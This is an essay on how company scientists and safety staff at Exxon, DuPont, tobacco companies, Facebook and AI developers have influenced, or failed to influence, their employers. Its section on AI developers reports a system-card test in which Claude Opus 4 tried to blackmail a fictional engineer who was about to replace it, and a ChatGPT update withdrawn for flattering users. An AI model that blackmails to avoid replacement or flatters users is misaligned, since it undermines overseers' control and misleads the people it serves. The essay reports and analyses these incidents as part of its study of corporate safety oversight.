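Exxon's climate scientists had far more freedom to publish than Philip Morris's scientists, but Exxon acted on their findings hardly more than Philip Morris did. In July 1977 James Black, a scientist at Exxon's research subsidiary, briefed the company's management committee. He gave an estimate that doubling atmospheric carbon dioxide would warm the planet by 1 to 3 degrees Celsius, and the poles by 10, according to Climate Files' *1978 Exxon Memo on Greenhouse Effect for Exxon Corporation Management Committee*. In the written version, *The Greenhouse Effect* (1978), Black told managers that hard decisions about energy might become critical in five to ten years.

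Exxon responded with research. In a letter that December (Exxon 1978), one of its scientists proposed equipping a tanker to measure how much carbon dioxide the oceans absorb, and testing about a hundred bottles of old wine for traces of the air in which the grapes had grown. He wanted a team credible enough to "carry bad news, if any, to the corporation", and he expected the work to be good for public relations. Inside Climate News reported that the tanker project had a budget of more than $1 million over three years, while the research subsidiary's total budget was about $300 million a year.

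In September 1982 Roger Cohen, who ran a laboratory at Exxon, described a clear scientific consensus that a doubling of atmospheric carbon dioxide would cause about 3 degrees of warming, give or take 1.5. His group had tested one of the more serious objections, from Reginald Newell of MIT, who proposed that extra evaporation at the equator would greatly reduce the warming. Their model showed less warming at the equator but more at the poles, so the global average stayed within the consensus range. Cohen set out a timetable for publishing the work, subject to the company's formal clearance.

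That November Glaser, the manager of Exxon's environmental affairs programmes, circulated a longer briefing to managers, *CO2 "Greenhouse" Effect* (1982). His office wrote that preventing global warming would require sharp cuts in fossil fuel use, and marked the document "not to be distributed externally", according to PBS's *Investigation finds Exxon ignored its own early climate change warnings*.

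Four decades later, in *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (2023), Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes compared the forecasts with the temperatures that followed, up to 2019 at the latest. They used every temperature projection they could find in company documents and papers from 1977 to 2003. Of the 16 they found, 12 came from models that the company's scientists had built or run, and four came from outside research that the scientists had passed on to colleagues.

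Ten of the 16 projections matched the observed warming within statistical uncertainty. Twelve matched when differences between the expected and actual build-up of greenhouse gases were taken into account. The top of the headline range of 63 to 83 percent comes from counting each graph or table as one projection, which gives 10 matches out of 12. The projections averaged 0.20 degrees of warming per decade, compared with 0.19 in independent models of the period.

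The paper also gives each projection a "skill score". A perfect forecast scores 100 percent, and one that does no better than assuming no warming scores zero. If the temperature rose by 0.20 degrees per decade, a prediction of 0.15 would score about 75 percent, because its error is a quarter of the error from predicting no change. The 16 projections averaged 67 percent. The company's own models averaged 72 percent, and independent models averaged 69 percent. The earliest projection, which Black had shown to managers, scored lowest. It overstated the warming so much that a forecast of no change would have been more accurate.

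Exxon's executives could therefore have reasonably doubted Black's numbers in 1977, but by the mid-1980s they had forecasts as good as anyone's. Yet their successors told the public that nobody could make such forecasts. ExxonMobil's chief executive Lee Raymond called climate models "completely unproven" in 1999, and his successor, Rex Tillerson, called them "not competent" in 2013.

ExxonMobil rejects the charge. Its spokesman Todd Spitler argued that the company's understanding developed along with that of other scientists, and that it had made more than 50 peer-reviewed papers publicly available, according to Scientific American's *Exxon's Own Models Predicted Global Warming*. Common Dreams quoted more of his statement, in which he also accused critics of recasting "well-intended, internal policy debates" as a disinformation campaign. *Exxon accurately predicted global warming from 1970s*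 mentions that the company won a New York trial in 2019 over claims that it misled investors about climate change. Oreskes did three and a half hours of paid consulting in 2017 for a law firm that represents plaintiffs suing oil companies. She and her co-authors state that the firm had no role in the study.

Spitler's answer is a fairly good rebuttal to the charge of suppression. Ed Garvey, who worked on the tanker project, told Scientific American that the company never tried to steer his team's research. But Spitler's answer doesn't explain why executives publicly disparaged models that matched their own scientists' work. Academic papers reach few voters, and the scientists who wrote the company's papers had no control over its advertisements or its lobbying coalition.

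Exxon's scientists soon lost much of their ability to do research, too. The company cut its annual climate research budget by well over half in the 1980s, and its scientists published no peer-reviewed climate papers for five years, according to Inside Climate News' *Exxon Made Deep Cuts in Climate Research Budget in the 1980s*. Oil prices were collapsing, so the cuts may not have been a punishment for unwelcome findings. A company can close a research team because profits have fallen, even if no one objects to what the team found.

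Secrecy did more damage in the tobacco case than in the oil case. Academics were reaching the same conclusions about the climate as Exxon, so the public would have had the science even if the company had published nothing. But DeNoble believed that in 1986 outside researchers were still not close to doing work like his.

### DuPont and the ozone layer

In 1979 an Exxon employee offered colleagues a lesson from the chemical industry, which had been doing too little work on substitutes when the US government banned aerosols containing chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs). DuPont was the largest maker of CFCs, which also went into refrigerators and air conditioners. In March 1988 it announced that it would phase them out. That decision is a good test of whether company scientists can ever get their employer to give up a profitable product.

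DuPont's scientists helped change the company's position on CFCs. In early March 1988, its chief executive, Richard Heckert, was still telling senators that the evidence didn't justify drastic cuts. Later that month, a panel organised by NASA concluded that the ozone layer was thinning over the northern hemisphere as well as Antarctica. Mack McFarland, a DuPont atmospheric scientist, had contributed to the panel's work and could explain to executives why they should believe it. The company reversed its position within about ten days.

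But most of the causes lay outside DuPont. Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, had identified the danger in 1974. British scientists reported the Antarctic ozone hole in 1985. Two years later governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to halve CFC production, so DuPont was already facing a shrinking market. It also hoped to sell the replacements, and CFCs brought in only a small share of its revenue. DuPont had capable scientists throughout, but it had cut back its work on substitutes around 1980, when the threat of further regulation faded.

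McFarland probably deserves more credit for the speed of the decision than for its direction. Without him, executives might have spent another year disputing the panel's methods, but the treaty would have required them to cut production anyway. A scientist in his position in 1980 would have had the same access to executives, but much weaker evidence and no treaty to support their case.

### Publication at AI developers

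AI developers also employ people to study the harms of their products, and decide which findings to publish. In December 2025 *WIRED* reported that some current and former OpenAI employees thought the company had become reluctant to publish research on the economic damage AI might do. At least two members of its economic research team had left. One of them wrote in a farewell message that the team was torn between rigorous analysis and acting as an advocacy arm for the company. OpenAI answered that the team did rigorous work on both benefits and disruption, and that the company had hired a chief economist and widened its research.

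Outsiders can't easily settle this because they would need to see unpublished papers. Most of the critics were anonymous, and OpenAI's researchers had published uncomfortable findings before. In 2023 they estimated that language models could affect at least a tenth of the tasks done by about 80 percent of American workers. But managers can also shape results by choosing which questions researchers study, which leaves no withdrawn paper for a congressman to find. This matters especially for economic research, since only the company has full records of how its customers use the product.

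AI developers publish much more about dangerous model behaviour than tobacco or oil companies did about the dangers of their products. Philip Morris never gave its customers a summary of DeNoble's results, whereas AI developers release many new models with a system card, which describes the tests staff ran and what they found. In the May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic reported that in one test the model had tried to blackmail a fictional engineer who was about to replace it.

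Regular publication also makes omissions easier to notice. Nobody outside Philip Morris was expecting its paper on lever-pressing rats, so few people noticed when it didn't appear. If a developer has published results from a particular test for its last four models and omits them for the fifth, somebody will ask why, and an employee who wants them included can cite the precedent. She still depends on the company, which chooses the tests, edits the report and can narrow the format later. A system card also usually appears after the company has decided to release the model, when it is late to change anyone's mind.

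The reports that AI developers publish after something goes wrong can show how much influence staff had beforehand. In spring 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to one of its ChatGPT models because the model flattered users too much. The company said that some of its expert testers had felt before the release that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but that it had gone ahead because trials with users looked good. Few tobacco executives volunteered such an admission. OpenAI also said it would give such concerns more weight in future and treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a release. If it keeps to that, testers will have gained some power to make the company act, which DeNoble never had and Exxon's scientists couldn't get by publishing.

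## Safer products that also protect sales

Even when scientists get their company to sell a safer product, the total harm may not fall. Each use does less damage, but the improvement may attract customers or keep those who were about to quit, and regulators may leave the product alone because of it.

A safer product can still increase total harm if its number of users grows enough, and this is mainly a danger when the safety improvement is small. A hypothetical company has 1,000 users, who each suffer 100 units of harm. If a redesign cuts the harm per user by 20 percent and the number of users then rises by 30 percent, total harm rises by 4 percent, from 100,000 units to 104,000. With a 20 percent cut, total harm falls only if the number of users grows by less than 25 percent. With a 95 percent cut, the number of users would have to grow twentyfold for total harm to return to its original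 level.

The result also depends on what the 300 new customers would have done otherwise. If they would have used nothing, each now suffers 80 units of harm. If they would have bought a rival's unimproved product, each is 20 units better off, and the two companies' combined harm has fallen by 20 percent, from 130,000 units to 104,000. The redesign reduces total harm if more than 40 of the 300 came from the rival, but nobody could tell how many did from the company's own sales figures.

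The US Institute of Medicine warned that a less toxic cigarette could fail to reduce harm across the population if non-smokers took it up, smokers who might have quit kept smoking, or former smokers started again. Givelber (2005) cites this warning in *Pure Smoke*, a law review article on the search for a safer cigarette.

### Filters and low-tar cigarettes

In the 1950s, cigarette companies responded to evidence linking smoking to cancer by adding filters and then competing to advertise the lowest tar, the sticky residue of smoke that contains many of its carcinogens. Laboratories measured tar with a machine that took the same puffs from every cigarette. But people smoke for nicotine, and when a cigarette delivers less of it, they inhale harder, which researchers call compensation. A smoker who draws twice as much smoke from a cigarette that measures half the tar gets as much tar as before.

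A person could sincerely believe that low-tar cigarettes were safer. From 1969 Gio Gori ran a programme on less hazardous cigarettes at the National Cancer Institute, a US government body, and argued that people might smoke sufficiently weak cigarettes at a tolerable risk. According to Givelber, Gori later recognised that smokers compensated for the weaker smoke and that the testing machines underestimated what they inhaled. The institute eventually concluded that light cigarettes do not reduce the health risks of smoking. A reformer inside a tobacco company could have seen the machine readings fall year after year and thought she was succeeding.

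Low-tar cigarettes hardly reduced the harm to each smoker, so anyone who kept smoking because of them was worse off than if they had quit. In her 2006 ruling, Judge Kessler also found that the companies had distorted the truth about these cigarettes to discourage smokers from quitting (CNNMoney, 2006). She wrote in her opinion's headings that the companies knew smokers used low-tar claims as an excuse not to quit, and that they publicly denied that compensation was nearly complete (reproduced in the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *Judge Kessler's Findings*). She barred words such as "light" and "mild" and ordered the companies to publish corrections (Los Angeles Times, *Big Tobacco Is Guilty of Conspiracy*). The newspaper and television corrections did not run until 2017 and 2018, after years of appeals (American Lung Association, *The Gavel that Unraveled the Tobacco Industry*).

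### The palladium cigarette and Premier

Some company scientists tried to make cigarettes that really were less toxic. William Farone spent eight years on this at Philip Morris and said in Washington Post Magazine's *Reengineering the Cig* (1999) that he never heard anyone there deny that smoking caused cancer. James Mold got closer to a product at Liggett, a smaller company. According to SourceWatch's *James D. Mold*, he worked on it for 25 years and had concluded that smoking contributed to lung cancer.

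Mold's team added nitrates and palladium, a metal used in cars' catalytic converters, to the tobacco. When researchers painted residue from the smoke on mice, tumours grew much less than with residue from ordinary cigarettes. Liggett spent about $15 million on the project and looked for palladium to begin production, but abandoned the project in 1978 or 1979.

Mold gave two reasons. The first was that Liggett, like Philip Morris, had reason to fear that plaintiffs would treat safety research as an admission, and a finished product would also let them ask why it hadn't come sooner. One executive wrote that any domestic activity would increase the risk of cancer litigation on existing products, according to SourceWatch. The second was pressure from rivals. Some accounts name Philip Morris, but the government's proposed findings in the case before Kessler named Brown & Williamson, which had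 allegedly threatened Liggett's "very existence" and its place in the industry's joint legal defence (SourceWatch's *Project XA*).

Nobody knows whether the cigarette would have prevented cancer in people. R. J. Reynolds, which tried putting palladium in a filter, said that selling the filter would use up the world's palladium within a year, but Mold disagreed. Liggett's decision apparently didn't depend on either question, since better results from Mold would also have been more useful to a plaintiff.

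Reynolds went further with Premier, and there the push came from a senior executive. In 1981 Gerald Long proposed a product that would relieve smokers' worries and let former smokers enjoy the habit again. He was aiming for one of the outcomes the Institute of Medicine later warned about. The finished cigarette used a heating element to warm the tobacco without burning it. This removed many of the carcinogens and left a smoke of mostly water and glycerol, with nicotine.

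Reynolds's lawyers allowed sales staff to call Premier "cleaner" but not "safer". An unnamed employee asked why staff were working so hard to make it safe if the company wasn't going to sell it as safe. Medical groups also opposed Premier. The American Medical Association and the main heart, lung and cancer charities petitioned the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to regulate it, and Reynolds replied that the agency had no jurisdiction because the company made no health claims (Los Angeles Times' *Health Officials Urge FDA to Ban ‘Smokeless’ Cigarette*).

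Premier went on sale in Arizona and Missouri in October 1988. Reynolds withdrew it the following February, when shipments were 95 percent below projections. Time reported that Premier had cost more than $300 million over seven years and that most consumers thought it tasted and smelled awful.

Lawyers were not the only cause of all this. Givelber points out that British companies faced far less risk of lawsuits and still denied that smoking caused disease. He thinks regulation, marketing and the opposition of health groups may have mattered as much. PBS's *"Safer" Cigarettes* explains that the first company with a convincing safe cigarette could have taken customers from all the others. But cigarettes sold on taste and on how much they reassured smokers. Low-tar cigarettes did well enough on both without making anyone healthier, whereas Premier removed carcinogens but tasted terrible.

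### Philip Morris International and its foundation

Philip Morris International (PMI), which sells Marlboro outside the United States, now says it wants to replace cigarettes. Its smoke-free products include ZYN nicotine pouches, VEEV e-cigarettes and IQOS, which heats tobacco.

The public-health case for such products is much stronger than it was for low tar, because most of the harm comes from the smoke, not the nicotine. *Tobacco Litigation, E-Cigarettes, and the Cigarette Endgame* quotes an argument that if cigarettes disappeared and smokeless nicotine stayed on sale, the great majority of deaths from tobacco would disappear too. If a product is a tenth as harmful as smoking, a smoker who switches completely gains as much as nine non-smokers together lose by taking it up. But a smoker who uses pouches on aeroplanes and cigarettes everywhere else may gain very little, and one who would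 otherwise have quit is worse off.

American regulators have accepted part of this case. In June 2026 the FDA gave 20 ZYN products a modified-risk authorisation, which lets a company advertise reduced risk. The law requires the agency to consider the effect on people who don't use tobacco as well as on those who do. Philip Morris International (2026) reported with its third-quarter results that the FDA had authorised the sale of 11 varieties of a stronger pouch in August.

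The same results show how far PMI is from giving up cigarettes:

| PMI, third quarter of 2026 | Cigarettes | Smoke-free products |
|---|---|---|
| Units shipped | 158.0 billion | 48.2 billion |
| Change in units over a year | None | Up 2.7 percent |
| Change in revenue over a year | Up 6.4 percent | Up 4.1 percent |

Smoke-free products brought in about 42 percent of Philip Morris International's revenue in the first nine months of the year. But their third-quarter share was barely different from the 41 percent the company reported a year earlier (Philip Morris International, 2025). The company expects its total volume to grow for a sixth year running, and its chief executive, Jacek Olczak, praised the "exceptional results of our combustible business".

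Critics can fairly say that a company phasing out cigarettes would not be so pleased about selling them, but flat shipments don't prove that smokers aren't switching. PMI's share of cigarette sales rose from 25.5 to 25.9 percent while its shipments stayed level, which suggests that the whole market shrank by about 1.5 percent and that PMI took sales from its rivals. PMI said in 2025 that heated tobacco made up more than half of nicotine consumption in 14 of Japan's 20 largest cities. That is a large change, although market share doesn't measure how many heated tobacco users would otherwise have quit.

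PMI also paid for research on ending smoking. In September 2017 Derek Yach, a former World Health Organization (WHO) official, launched the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World, to which PMI promised about $80 million a year for 12 years. Yach argued that despite decades of tobacco control, more than a billion people still smoked and one of them died every six seconds (Tobacco Reporter's *Foundation commits to end smoking* (2017)). He reasoned that if governments and charities wouldn't pay for enough research, he could at least put a cigarette company's money to good use.

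WHO refused to work with the foundation from the start. Researchers who study the industry have called the foundation a scientific lobby group that increased the amount of industry-funded research in journals while obscuring the source of the money, according to *Global Action to End Smoking*, a page on TobaccoTactics, a website run by critics of the industry. The foundation had received $407 million by the end of 2023. PMI ended the agreement in October 2023 with a final payment of $140 million, and Cliff Douglas, a tobacco control veteran, took over the foundation. He said he had made the company "throw the money over the wall, turn around, and walk away" (Vaping Post's *The Foundation for a Smoke Free World Unveils New Name Logo and Website* (2024)).

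The foundation changed its name to Global Action to End Smoking in May 2024, and a month later WHO's *Alert on Philip Morris-funded Foundation name change* (2024) urged governments to stay away from it. Douglas left in 2025. The organisation says it takes no tobacco money, though its bylaws don't rule this out. It still relies mainly on money PMI gave it earlier, and it had $115.4 million left at the end of 2025.

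If PMI hoped to buy acceptance from the world's leading health body, it failed. It may have had more success with individual scientists and officials, but that is harder to measure. Whether or not Yach was sincere, his position was weak. The value of smoke-free products depends on whether they replace cigarettes, and although he could decide who received grants, he had no say in how many cigarettes PMI sold.

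### Does safety work speed up AI?

Liggett and Reynolds couldn't advertise a safer cigarette without admitting that the others were dangerous. AI developers already say that their models may be dangerous, so they can advertise safety work freely. Many of their customers also want safer models. A bank, for example, doesn't want a model that insults account holders or invents interest rates. A reformer can therefore get a safer model released more easily than Mold could get a safer cigarette released, and her work is more likely to increase sales.

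Some people who worry about AI argue that safety work does harm because it makes models easier to sell, and the revenue pays for bigger models, which brings dangerous abilities sooner. Their usual example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and developers train the model to give the kind those people prefer. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published an influential version in 2017, partly as work on safety. In 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. ChatGPT, which used the technique, came out that November and drew a great deal of money into the industry.

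Defenders reply that the same work lowers the risk whoever builds the models. Developers can copy a published method even if they would never have paid for the research, and a cautious company that withdrew would leave its customers to less careful rivals. Defenders can also argue that somebody would soon have found such a profitable technique anyway. That is probably true, but it means the researchers deserve less credit for the safety gain, to the same degree that they deserve less blame for speeding up development.

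The invented company's arithmetic applies directly to everyday harms, such as bad medical advice. A catastrophe is different because a single model could cause it, however few customers the developer had. If developers released ten generations of models in a decade, each with a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 9.6 percent. If safety work cut the risk per generation to 0.8 percent but the extra revenue allowed 13 generations in the same decade, the chance would rise to 9.9 percent.

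But the three extra generations would presumably have come later anyway. If so, the safety work has made all 13 less dangerous, and the downside of speed is the lost time. Losing a few years could matter a lot if governments would have used them to pass good laws, but it would matter little if nobody would have done anything.

Something like compensation can also happen with AI. If a model makes half as many serious mistakes, a company may let it move money or change software without approval, and mistakes in those tasks do far more harm. Tests before release wouldn't reveal this, because they measure the model under the developer's conditions, much as the smoking machine measured cigarettes.

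The accusation applies to some policy staff more than others. Those who write usage rules that reassure corporate buyers probably help sales. A safety officer who delays a release for more tests costs the company money, at least at first, although the delay may later become a selling point.

AI developers hold much of the data that could settle the dispute over everyday harms. They could count serious incidents per million uses before and after adding a safeguard, track total use, and ask new customers what they would have used otherwise. The same kind of randomised experiment that measures harm could also show whether a safeguard increases sales, by comparing what business customers spend with and without it. If spending hardly differs, the claim that the safeguard finances faster development is weak. If spending is much higher with the safeguard, outsiders would still need to know whether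 the company spent the extra revenue on larger models, and whether investors would have funded those models anyway.

Evidence about rivals would also help. If they adopt a safety method within months of its publication, that would give some support to the claim that the method lowers risk no matter who builds the models. The critics are more likely to be right if rivals copy only the parts that please customers. None of this evidence would measure the chance of a catastrophe, so people could agree on all the data and still disagree about whether the extra speed was worth it.

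## Integrity teams under growth targets

Facebook was well placed to run experiments on its News Feed, the scroll of posts users see. Its integrity teams, created in 2017, could therefore estimate how much harm a safeguard would prevent and how much it would reduce activity. They could also write the code for it, but they needed other people's permission to launch it.

### The approval process

A project usually began when data scientists noticed a harm. Engineers then changed the ranking algorithm, the software that chooses and orders posts, and tested the result before a review meeting. Frances Haugen worked on Civic Integrity, the Facebook team that dealt with elections and politics. She told the January 6th Select Committee, which investigated the 2021 attack on the US Capitol, that launch reviews took about two hours every Thursday (*Continued Interview of Frances Haugen*, 2021). At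 one of them, staff discussed a loophole. When Facebook took down a violent group, the organisers could start another with the same name and administrators but a clean record. Haugen said those at the meeting ruled out aggressive action because it would slightly slow the growth of groups.

Proposals that got further faced a review process that employees nicknamed "Eat Your Veggies". *Facebook Executives Shut Down Efforts to Make the Site Less Divisive* (Horwitz and Seetharaman, 2020) reported that every significant ranking change from the integrity teams needed approval from engineering managers and from the public policy, legal, marketing and public relations departments. If they couldn't agree, Mark Zuckerberg decided. Even if each of the five groups independently approved 80 percent of proposals, only 33 percent would win approval from all five.

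The public policy office, which dealt with governments, mattered most. Its head, Joel Kaplan, had been a deputy chief of staff to George W. Bush. Bad reviews from his team killed a system for classifying highly polarised content. In December 2020 an employee wrote that policy staff "commonly veto launches which have significant negative impacts on politically sensitive actors", according to Bloomberg News' *Facebook Hobbled Team Tasked With Stemming Harmful Content*. The employee wanted a firewall between staff with political roles and those who designed the platform.

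The case for the process was reasonable. Lindsey Shepard, who helped set it up, worried that overzealous engineers might let their politics influence what billions of people saw. Kaplan said he was trying to bring discipline and rigour to vetting changes that might have unintended effects. But the department doing the vetting needed politicians' goodwill, which made it a poor judge of whether a change was politically fair.

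Some safeguards survived only in a weaker form, so counting the safeguards that launched can overstate what integrity teams achieved. Facebook's metrics gave someone who interacted with 1,500 posts far more influence than someone who interacted with 15, and the most active accounts were unusually partisan. Carlos Gomez Uribe, who led the News Feed integrity team, proposed reducing the spread of posts that these accounts favoured. Executives objected that this could hurt a Girl Scout troop that posted a lot to sell cookies. Zuckerberg heard both sides in a short meeting, approved the change with its weighting cut by 80 percent, and asked staff not to bring him something like that again. Uribe left within the year.

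### The 2018 ranking change

In January 2018 Zuckerberg announced that the News Feed would favour "meaningful social interactions", or MSI, over videos and articles that people consumed passively. Hagey and Horwitz (2021), in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, reported two motives. One was research suggesting that passive consumption was bad for users, and Zuckerberg said he expected people to spend less time on the site. The other was that comments, likes and reshares had fallen through 2017, and staff feared that users would eventually leave.

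Facebook gave a post one point for each like, five for each emoji reaction or reshare without text, and 30 for each significant comment. It then applied multipliers for how closely the users were connected. Before those multipliers, a post about a kitten with 100 likes would earn 100 points, while an insult with ten likes, ten angry faces and ten long comments would earn 360.

Time on the site fell, as Zuckerberg had predicted, and the number of daily users mostly rose in tests. But data scientists soon warned that publishers and political parties were turning to outrage. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the change had raised the share of its posts that were negative from 50 to 80 percent. That is one party's account of its own conduct, though Facebook's researchers heard similar complaints in Spain, Taiwan and India.

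Integrity staff proposed several fixes. In April 2019, for example, a data scientist suggested limiting "deep reshares", posts that reach people who are neither friends nor followers of the original poster. Haugen said Facebook refused because the limit would have reduced content on the platform. A spokesman said the company did use the measure, but only rarely, because it also affected harmless posts.

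Another fix removed the boost for posts that people were likely to share or comment on further down a chain of reshares. It reduced false content in tests on civic and health posts, and Facebook made the change for those subjects in spring 2020. Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on the problem, asked Zuckerberg to extend it. She reported that he was open to a test, but added, "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact." Facebook had adopted the MSI metric partly to make the site healthier, and two years later its executives were using it to turn down a fix.

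The narrower change was still a success, because falsehoods about voting and medicine probably do more damage than falsehoods about celebrities, and because the change lasted. Rosen, Facebook's vice president of integrity, wrote in *Our Comprehensive Approach to Protecting the US 2020 Elections Through Inauguration Day* (2021) that the company had begun phasing out such boosts for political and social posts in late 2019 and had kept to it. By the time he wrote this, Facebook was also testing a wider reduction for political content.

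Other safeguards were too weak to offset the algorithm's amplification. According to an October 2019 report, demoting a harmful post by 90 percent might achieve little when other parts of the algorithm had amplified it by a factor of hundreds. After a 300-fold boost, a post demoted by 90 percent would still have 30 times its original reach.

### Emergency measures in 2020

Before the 2020 US election, Civic Integrity staff prepared 63 temporary "break the glass" measures to slow the spread of harmful posts. Some colleagues resisted, but the team eventually won over Zuckerberg and other executives, according to a staff draft from the January 6th Select Committee (2023). Most of the details remain secret. Jackson (2024), in *We Know a Little About Meta’s “Break Glass” Measures*, described 12 that appear in the draft, which he had helped to write. They include these:

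| Measure | What Facebook did with it |
|---|---|
| Demote likely hate speech and incitement | Ended it in early December, restored it after 6 January |
| Demote posts matching claims of voter fraud | Ended it on 30 November, restored it after 6 January, ended it again in late January |
| Demote videos from low-quality news publishers | Kept it |
| Stop recommending groups less than 21 days old | Kept it |
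| Certain other limits on groups | Dropped them after a study found a high cost to group growth |

The loophole Haugen had seen became less useful under the rule on new groups, so a proposal that failed at one meeting could partly succeed later. The team's evidence alone hadn't persuaded executives, and they seemingly acted because they had grown more worried about a scandal.

Facebook said it ended some measures because warning signs, such as spikes in reported posts, had returned to normal. Rosen added that many measures stayed in place until the inauguration, and that the people who broke the law and those who incited them were responsible for the attack. The committee's staff put more blame on Facebook's leaders, who hesitated to act against the "Stop the Steal" groups that were spreading false claims of fraud. But the staff attributed this hesitation more to fear of angering Republican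 politicians than to the pursuit of engagement. If the staff were right, removing the growth targets would not have been enough to free the integrity teams.

There is some evidence that the measures reduced the reach of the content they targeted. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, found that untrustworthy outlets' share of news views on Facebook fell by about 24 percent while the measures were probably in force. They couldn't match the fall to particular measures because Facebook hadn't published the dates. Twitter estimated that its demotions cut views of labelled tweets and hashtags by 40 percent in election week and by about 80 percent by mid-December.

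It is unclear whether this changed anyone's mind. In 2026 Meta and academic researchers published an experiment from the same election, in which most users rarely saw untrustworthy sources and removing them had no measurable effect on beliefs. University of Technology Sydney's *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026) warns that platforms may use the result to clear themselves of blame. The result doesn't rule out an effect on the small groups who saw a lot of this material, and some people organising in Stop the Steal groups may already have believed the election was stolen.

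### Breaking up Civic Integrity

Civic Integrity grew out of a team that built election-day reminders and tools for voters. When Zuckerberg agreed in 2018 that it should also police harmful political content, he gave it no extra staff at first, a former employee told Bloomberg. By late 2020 the team had roughly 300 people. In early December, a month after the election, Facebook moved them into a larger organisation called Central Integrity, under Rosen. The team's head, Samidh Chakrabarti, was on leave, and Heath reported in The Information that he was expected to look for a new role when he returned.

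Haugen called the team's break-up a betrayal of people who had sacrificed a great deal to protect the election, and it helped persuade her to seek outside help. Rosen denied that Facebook had disbanded the team. He told TIME that the company had "integrated it into a larger Central Integrity team" to apply the election work to other subjects, such as health.

His explanation is plausible. A safeguard for election posts can often be used on medical ones, and staff who sit with product engineers hear about plans earlier. Companies also reorganise for routine reasons. In February 2020, for example, Facebook had moved some of Haugen's engineers because their manager lacked a background in data or AI. But December was a bad time to reorganise because false claims of fraud were still spreading, and the company hadn't shown that the team would keep its influence under the new structure.

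One way to judge such a claim is to check who still does the work two years later. Editor & Publisher's *As midterms loom, elections are no longer top priority for Meta CEO* reported that by the 2022 midterms, about 60 people at Meta, Facebook's parent company, focused primarily on elections. Meta answered that hundreds of people across its teams worked on them. Both could be true, but people who work on elections part-time can more easily drop them when their managers want something else. Meta also dissolved its Responsible Innovation team in 2022, again arguing that teams for specific issues would work better than a single team (GamesIndustry.biz's *Meta disbands Responsible Innovation team*).

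### Twitter after 2022 and Meta in 2025

Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022 and dismissed about half of its 7,500 employees the following week, saying the company was losing more than $4 million a day. Yoel Roth, the head of trust and safety, said his organisation had lost only about 15 percent of its staff. He resigned days later, and the cuts continued. By May 2023 the company had cut its trust and safety staff from 4,062 to 2,849, and the number of engineers among them from 279 to 55, according to figures it gave Australia's eSafety Commissioner.

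Twitter's data from 2020 suggest that more staff can speed up enforcement. Before the election, Twitter covered the most prominent rule-breaking tweets with a warning that users had to click through. Overall, about half the views of those tweets came after the warning went up, compared with over 80 percent in election week, when Twitter had the most people working on this. But Musk thought the old rules suppressed legitimate speech, so he wouldn't have accepted faster enforcement as a reason to keep the staff.

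In January 2025 Meta changed its rules more than its staffing. Zuckerberg replaced third-party fact-checking in the United States with notes written by users, loosened the rules on subjects such as immigration and gender, and restored recommendations of political content. Automated systems would look mainly for illegal and severe violations. Kaplan, by then head of global affairs, said that one or two in every ten removals might have been mistakes. Zuckerberg admitted that Meta would "catch less bad stuff".

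Meta's figures for the first quarter of 2025 fit both statements. It reported about half as many enforcement mistakes in the United States, while violent and graphic material on Facebook rose from 0.06–0.07 percent of views to about 0.09 percent. People can reasonably disagree about whether that was a good trade-off. The more worrying fact for internal reformers is that a chief executive could undo eight years of their work in one announcement, and no integrity manager could stop him.

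### Who can stop an AI release

Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* (2024) describes a cycle at Meta, Google and Twitter in which the company hires idealists to build safeguards, gradually loses interest, and eventually dissolves the team while saying that its work is now everyone's responsibility. OpenAI's record gives this theory some support. In May 2024, the month before the article appeared, the company dissolved its Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems smarter than people, after both team leaders resigned. It broke up its AGI Readiness team that October and its small Mission Alignment team in February 2026, and called the last change routine. It kept other safety teams, so we can't judge from the dissolutions alone how much safety work it lost.

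In July 2023 OpenAI promised its Superalignment team a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then, to use over four years. Jan Leike, who co-led the team, wrote when he left that it had sometimes struggled to get enough computing power. A promised allocation is of little use if the team has to ask for each instalment. The allocation would be safer if only the board could cut it, because it could then survive a new chief executive or a change of mind by the current one.

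Reporting lines can also be fragile. Chris Cox, Facebook's chief product officer, championed its early integrity projects, although he lost most of the fights he took on. When he left, the remaining staff had no high-level advocate. An AI safety team that depends on one sympathetic executive is vulnerable in the same way. A team is also in trouble if its findings must pass through the government affairs office, which may be trying to persuade senators that the product is safe.

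Safety staff also need a measure of their own that can stop a launch. Facebook's teams could measure harm very well, but a change that reduced it could still be rejected if it also lowered meaningful social interactions (MSI), the company's engagement metric. At an AI developer, the measure would be a limit on some dangerous ability, set before testing begins and applied regardless of the model's expected revenue.

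AI policy staff do have one advantage over Facebook's integrity teams. At Facebook the harmful feature was usually already running, and it kept running while staff argued about it. A new AI model stays off the market until somebody approves it, so delay before release favours the reviewer. This helps the people who oversee safety commitments much more than those who write usage rules, since a new usage rule usually restricts a product that customers have already bought.

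The written power to withhold that approval varies a lot between developers. At Anthropic, the Responsible Scaling Officer shares it with the chief executive. In October 2024 the company gave the post to a co-founder who was also its chief science officer. He was more senior than any Facebook integrity manager had been, but he was judging models that his own side of the company had built. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can only advise, but since September 2024 a board committee with no executives on it has had the authority to delay a launch.

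Elsewhere the rules are vaguer. Google DeepMind's September 2025 safety framework refers the decision to an "appropriate" corporate governance body, and Meta's February 2025 framework refers it to senior decision-makers. xAI's August 2025 framework makes particular employees responsible for particular risks. None of the three makes clear who, if anyone, could stop a release the chief executive wanted. When one of these companies delays a model, it would be useful to know who asked for the delay and whether the chief executive needed persuading.

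## Voluntary pledges and their reversal, from BP to AI developers

An employee who can't block a decision can still remind her chief executive of what he promised in public. A voluntary pledge is a company's promise to do something that no law requires, and it helps her only if breaking it would cost the company something. A promise to "support cleaner energy" is free to break, because nobody could say when the company had broken it. Five features make a pledge more costly to abandon:

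- a date by which the company must deliver
- a number it must reach
- a check by somebody the company doesn't control
- a penalty for falling short
- pay that managers lose if they fall short

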